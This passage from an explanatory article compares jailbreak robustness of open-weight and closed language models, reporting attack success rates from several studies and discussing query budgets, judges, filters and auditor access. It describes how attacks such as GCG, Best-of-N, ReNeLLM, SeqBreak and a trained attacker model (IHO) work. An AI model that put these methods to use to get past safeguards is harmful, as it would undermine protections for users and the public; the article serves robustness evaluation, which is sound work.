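At the false-alarm rate measured on the labelled sample, the judge would flag 37.9% of replies as unsafe even if none were, about twice the 18.65% that the benchmark reports. The judge must therefore make far fewer false alarms on the benchmark's replies than on the labelled sample, so the published error rates are unsuitable for correcting the benchmark's results.

All eight models are open-weight, so the benchmark can't yet show whether closed models do better. Maple and colleagues left closed models out because providers might keep the secret test prompts and their terms of service may forbid adversarial testing. They plan to add closed models in later versions.

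### Sending every model the same finished prompts

Testers can include gradient attacks in a text-only comparison by building the prompts on surrogate models and sending them unchanged to every target. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, did this as the first step of a study of defences. They took 100 harmful requests, allowed each transferred attack 15 queries per request, and counted a request as broken if any query worked. Two of these attacks, GCG and its variant DSN, which also penalises refusals, use gradients. The third, which they call Adaptive, appears to be LAA, the random search guided by log-probabilities.

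| Target | Year | Plain requests | GCG | DSN | Adaptive |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vicuna | 2023 | 83% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 7% | 42% | 97% | 2% |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 22% | 40% | 30% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 56% | 99% | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 7% | 15% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 5% | 2% | 2% | 44% |

Plain requests had 15 tries too, which is a useful control. On Claude Sonnet 4, GCG's suffixes did no better than asking 15 times.

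Which model looks safer depends on the choice of prompts. Llama 2 looks much weaker than Llama 3 against DSN prompts, and GPT-4o is weaker than Claude Sonnet 4 against both GCG and DSN prompts. Both rankings reverse with Adaptive prompts. Each set of prompts probably works better on models that resemble the one it came from.

Frozen gradient prompts can also be too weak to reveal much about a model's robustness. None of the three sets jailbroke GPT-4o on more than 15% of requests. SeqBreak, which hides the request inside a structured template and needs no surrogate, jailbroke it on 98% with a budget of 36 queries. It jailbroke Claude Sonnet 4 on 60% of requests and the other four models on at least 97%.

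Luo and Han switched off reasoning on every target so that all the models would generate replies in the same way. This makes the comparison more even, but the results may not apply to a model that people normally use with reasoning on.

### Allowing the same number of queries

Two attacks that need only text may still use very different numbers of queries. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, therefore fix a budget of $B$ replies from the target for each request. If $y_{i,b}$ is the target's reply to query $b$ for request $P_i$, and the judge $J$ returns 1 for compliance, the attack success rate (ASR) within the budget is

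$$\mathrm{ASR@}B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{1\le b\le B} J(y_{i,b},P_i)$$

The researchers ran 11 attacks on five models with a budget of $B = 100$ queries, using 200 HarmBench requests. They recommend publishing the success rate at every number of queries from 1 to $B$, because the ranking of the attacks depends on where one stops. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had succeeded on 60.5% of requests after five queries, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N, which resends the request with random changes to its text. After 100 queries, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%.

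These are their results for four attacks. The models date from 2024, except for OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which are from 2025:

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | The two gpt-oss models | GPT-4o (closed) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best-of-N | 96.0% | 93.0% | 92.0% and 71.0% | 54.5% |
| PAIR | 79.5% | 74.5% | 41.0% and 30.5% | 78.5% |
| TAP | 91.5% | 94.5% | 58.0% and 22.5% | 85.0% |
| ReNeLLM | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% and 97.0% | 98.5% |

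Both open-weight gpt-oss models withstood PAIR and TAP much better than GPT-4o, a closed model from the same company, but did worse than GPT-4o under Best-of-N. ReNeLLM, which rewords a request and embeds it in another task, broke every model on nearly every request, so its results don't show which model is more robust. A closed model is not necessarily more robust when access and the number of queries are the same.

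Attacks that send the same number of queries to the target can take different amounts of effort. ReNeLLM needed 3.9 queries to the target on average, but it may call its helper model many times before it sends each one. He and colleagues count those calls separately instead of adding them to the query budget. They chose queries to the target as the main measure because anyone can count them, whereas outsiders can't see how much computing a closed model uses.

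A large budget also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, because testing stops at the first reply it accepts. Providers can suspend accounts but can't limit someone running their own copy of a model, so equal budgets are better suited to comparing refusals than to comparing the risks of two released models.

### Agreeing on one strong attack

Researchers can test any new image-classifier defence with a standard attack, AutoAttack. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, three of which use gradients and one of which uses only the classifier's output scores. *Black-Box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need* (Limbach, Dornbusch et al., 2026) credits standard attacks like this with largely ending inflated claims of robustness for image classifiers. Jailbreak researchers have no equivalent, and one that relied on gradients could not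 be run on closed models.

Limbach and colleagues propose Indirect Harm Optimization (IHO), which trains a separate language model to write the attacks. The attacking model writes prompts for a harmful request, the target replies, and a judge rates how harmful each reply is. Training then makes the attacking model more likely to write prompts like those that got more harmful replies, and the cycle repeats. The method computes gradients only in the tester's own attacking model, so it doesn't need access to the target's weights.

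The attacking model is a masked diffusion model, which fills gaps in a text using the words on both sides instead of writing strictly left to right. It can therefore start from the target behaviour and fill in a prompt that might lead to it.

A tester can train IHO against one target, or train it once and reuse it on new requests and models. Limbach and colleagues tested it on a model trained with Circuit Breakers and paired with a separate detector. IHO succeeded considerably more often than earlier attacks, without being adapted to the defence.

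To make IHO a fair standard, testers would have to agree on how to train it. If they trained it on an open-weight target and then used it unchanged on a closed one, they would again be comparing a direct attack with a transfer attack. Training it from scratch on each target, with the same number of queries, would avoid this.

An attack that relies on an attacking model and a judge could still fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. If a target refuses everything in similar words, the judge's ratings barely differ and the attacking model has little to learn from. The attacking model may also learn to exploit the judge's errors, as one trained with reinforcement learning did against StruQ. If everyone uses the same attack, developers can also train against it, as R2D2's developers did with GCG.

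### Do closed models still do better?

Xu and colleagues made the broadest comparison of open-weight and closed models under the same attacks. Twelve of the 13 attacks in their benchmark, Security Cube, need only text. The other, LAA, normally reads log-probabilities. LAA succeeded at least 91% of the time on all five open-weight models and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but no more than 5% of the time on the four newer closed models.

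Xu and colleagues don't explain how they ran LAA on closed models. They list it as a black-box attack that uses a surrogate, but elsewhere they call it gradient-based and white-box. Their results on Qwen2.5-Max, a closed model, suggest that the low figures don't reflect robustness. LAA succeeded on none of the HarmBench requests but on 74% of a second set that the researchers wrote.

It is safer to leave LAA out. The table gives each model's mean ASR on the HarmBench requests with and without it:

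| Model | Year | Weights available | All 13 attacks | Without LAA |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | Yes | 61.9% | 59.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | Yes | 41.6% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2024 | Yes | 56.6% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | Yes | 61.6% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | Yes | 61.8% | 58.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | No | 59.2% | 56.2% |
| o1-mini | 2024 | No | 16.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 2025 | No | 35.1% | 38.0% |
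| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | No | 23.6% | 25.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | No | 23.2% | 24.7% |

The five open-weight models average 32 points more than the four newer closed ones across all the attacks, and 27 points more without LAA. Most of the difference therefore remains when every attacker uses only text. But leaving out LAA reverses the order of one pair, with Llama 3 8B scoring slightly lower than Qwen2.5-Max.

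The lead also holds on the second set of requests, which a model is less likely to have seen in training. Across all 13 attacks, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B each averaged about 61%. Qwen2.5-Max averaged 43%, o1-mini 26% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 22%.

Government testers have also found large differences. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three open-weight DeepSeek models with four American ones as of September 2025. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. One of the American models, gpt-oss, is also open-weight. If the 8% is a simple average over the four, gpt-oss can't have complied with more than 32%, even if the other three refused every request. The gap then wouldn't be purely between open-weight and closed models.

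*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports a gap in the same direction. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems, though they jailbroke every system they tried. A model's capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted.

Differences among closed models can be just as large. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four of them under the same conditions in July 2026, using combinations of 67 known jailbreak techniques. They didn't rank any open-weight models. Their attacker sees only the replies but can supply a system prompt, invented earlier turns and images as well as the user's message. They call a combination a universal jailbreak if it works on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

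| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 combinations chosen by experts | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The $14,000 lower bound comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). A result of zero doesn't rule out universal jailbreaks, because up to about four in every 1,000 random combinations could still work without any turning up in the sample. Timm and colleagues also left out every attack that adapts to the target's replies or internals, from text-only searches to GCG, so they compared the models at equal access but only against attacks that don't adapt.

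### How much could filters explain?

Xu and colleagues attribute the newer models' robustness to better safety training and layered defences. But they tested the closed models only through interfaces that may include filters, so they can't tell how much of those models' robustness comes from training and how much from filters.

Their tests of defences give some idea of what a filter can do. They put Llama Guard, a freely available filter from Meta, in front of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and measured the share $\nu$ of successful attacks that it stopped. An attack that had succeeded at rate $\alpha$ then succeeds at rate

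$$\alpha_{\text{filtered}}=\alpha\,(1-\nu)$$

On Mistral, the filter stopped 99% of LAA's successes but only 25% of PAIR's. Applying the formula to each of the 13 attacks and averaging the results lowers Mistral's mean ASR from about 62% to 21% and Llama 3's from 42% to 17%. The newer closed models averaged between 17% and 35%, so one ordinary filter would give these two older open-weight models about the same scores. The closed models' scores alone are therefore no evidence of better refusal training, though this doesn't prove that filters produced them.

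Timm and colleagues intended to measure whole services, including filters and other monitoring. In its announcement, FAR.AI credits the most robust results to more than a year of investment in layered defences. The $14,000 bound is therefore useful for choosing between services, but it doesn't show how Claude Fable 5 would respond without its filters.

Filters may also have widened the gap that CAISI found. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models' weights locally instead of using the vendors' interfaces. CAISI could have done this with DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, but GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 have no public weights. Unless their developers made a special arrangement, CAISI would have had to test them through interfaces that may include filters.

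The gpt-oss models are the best evidence that filters aren't the whole explanation. Both have downloadable weights and resisted PAIR and TAP better than GPT-4o did. The larger one also had only a small resilience gap in the MLCommons tests. Training can evidently make an open-weight model fairly resistant to some text-only attacks.

A cleaner test would run the same attacks on a closed model with and without its filters, but only the developer can arrange this. Other testers could instead put the same filter around every open-weight model. This would make the systems more alike, but a provider's own filter might still be much better or worse than the testers' filter.

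### Giving testers more access to closed models

Text-only comparisons equalise access by ignoring what attackers could do with weights. The alternative is to give testers white-box access to closed models, so that they can run the same white-box attacks on open and closed models. Developers can already run these attacks privately on their own closed models, with their filters switched off.

However, a developer's own results are hard to compare with anyone else's. CYGNET's developers had full access to the model, yet their attacks succeeded far less often than those of human testers using an ordinary chat window. A developer has little incentive to find strong attacks that make its product look worse, and outsiders can't check how long it searched for them.

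Casper and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that outside auditors need white-box access because it lets them run stronger attacks, examine how a model reaches its answers, and fine-tune it to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. A developer could provide this access without giving auditors a copy of the weights. It could let them work on its premises, or run their code on its own computers and return only the results, with legal agreements to protect its secrets.

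For jailbreak comparisons, the interface could be narrow. To run GCG, an outside team needs a score for every possible token swap and the exact loss for each prompt it tries. The developer could calculate both on its own computers and return the numbers, and the team could run the same code on an open-weight model with the same budget and judge. This would still carry some risk, because the team could learn a good deal about the model from the numbers, and the finished prompts would work on the real service until the developer fixed the weakness.

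Outside evaluators rarely get such access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes them as often having limited access, information and time. CASCADE, Fair ASR, Security Cube and the AI Security Leaderboard all tested closed models with prompts or searches that did not use those models' gradients, so none of these studies shows how a closed model would rank under a direct white-box attack.

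### Estimating the missing white-box result

Without that access, a reader can at least ask how large the missing result would have to be to change a ranking. HarmBench's 2024 results allow a worked example with old models. For each model $m$, let $q_m$ be the highest ASR of any query-only attack and $w_m$ the highest of any direct attack, including those that use gradients or token probabilities. The difference

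$$\delta_m=w_m-q_m$$

is how much the extra access added in those tests. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure it for GPT-4 Turbo, but its value for open-weight models gives a range to try:

| Model | Highest query-only ASR ($q$) | Highest ASR of any direct attack ($w$) | Difference ($\delta$) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| R2D2 | 60.8% | 60.8% | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.3% | 32.5% | 23 |
| Llama 2 70B | 14.5% | 37.5% | 23 |
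| GPT-4 Turbo | 36.4% | 36.4% to 59.4% (estimated) | 0 to 23 (assumed) |

The estimated range for GPT-4 Turbo includes Llama 2 70B's 37.5%, so it doesn't settle which model is more robust under white-box access. GPT-4 Turbo would look slightly more robust if gradients and token probabilities added less than 1.1 points, and less robust, by as much as 22 points, if they added more. Llama 2 70B would therefore look more robust across most of the range, but the calculation gives no reason to treat every value in the range as equally likely.

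The calculation assumes that the differences seen on open-weight models carry over to closed ones, which could easily be wrong. R2D2's zero comes from training against GCG, and the Llama 2 models were unusually hard to break with text alone, so access to gradients could make a larger difference. GPT-4 Turbo was trained differently and may not resemble either.

The range also depends on how one applies the difference found in one model to another. For Llama 2 7B, the extra access multiplied the odds of success by 4.7. Multiplying GPT-4 Turbo's odds by the same factor gives a success rate of 73% instead of 59.4%. R2D2's highest score was 60.8%, so GPT-4 Turbo would look slightly more robust than R2D2 at 59.4% but clearly less robust at 73%.

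The estimate leaves out transfer attacks, but one such result, which needs only text access, can support a stronger conclusion. TAP prompts built on GPT-4 broke GPT-4 Turbo on 58.5% of requests. An attacker with GPT-4 Turbo's weights could send the same prompts, so the model's highest attack success rate is at least 58.5% at any level of access. Llama 2 70B's highest rate was 37.5% with every attack in the benchmark included. Llama 2 70B was therefore harder to break than GPT-4 Turbo on HarmBench's attacks.

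Even that order holds only for the attacks in HarmBench. Andriushchenko and colleagues later used log-probabilities and hand-written prompts to jailbreak both models on nearly every request they tried, so their attack showed no clear difference between the two.
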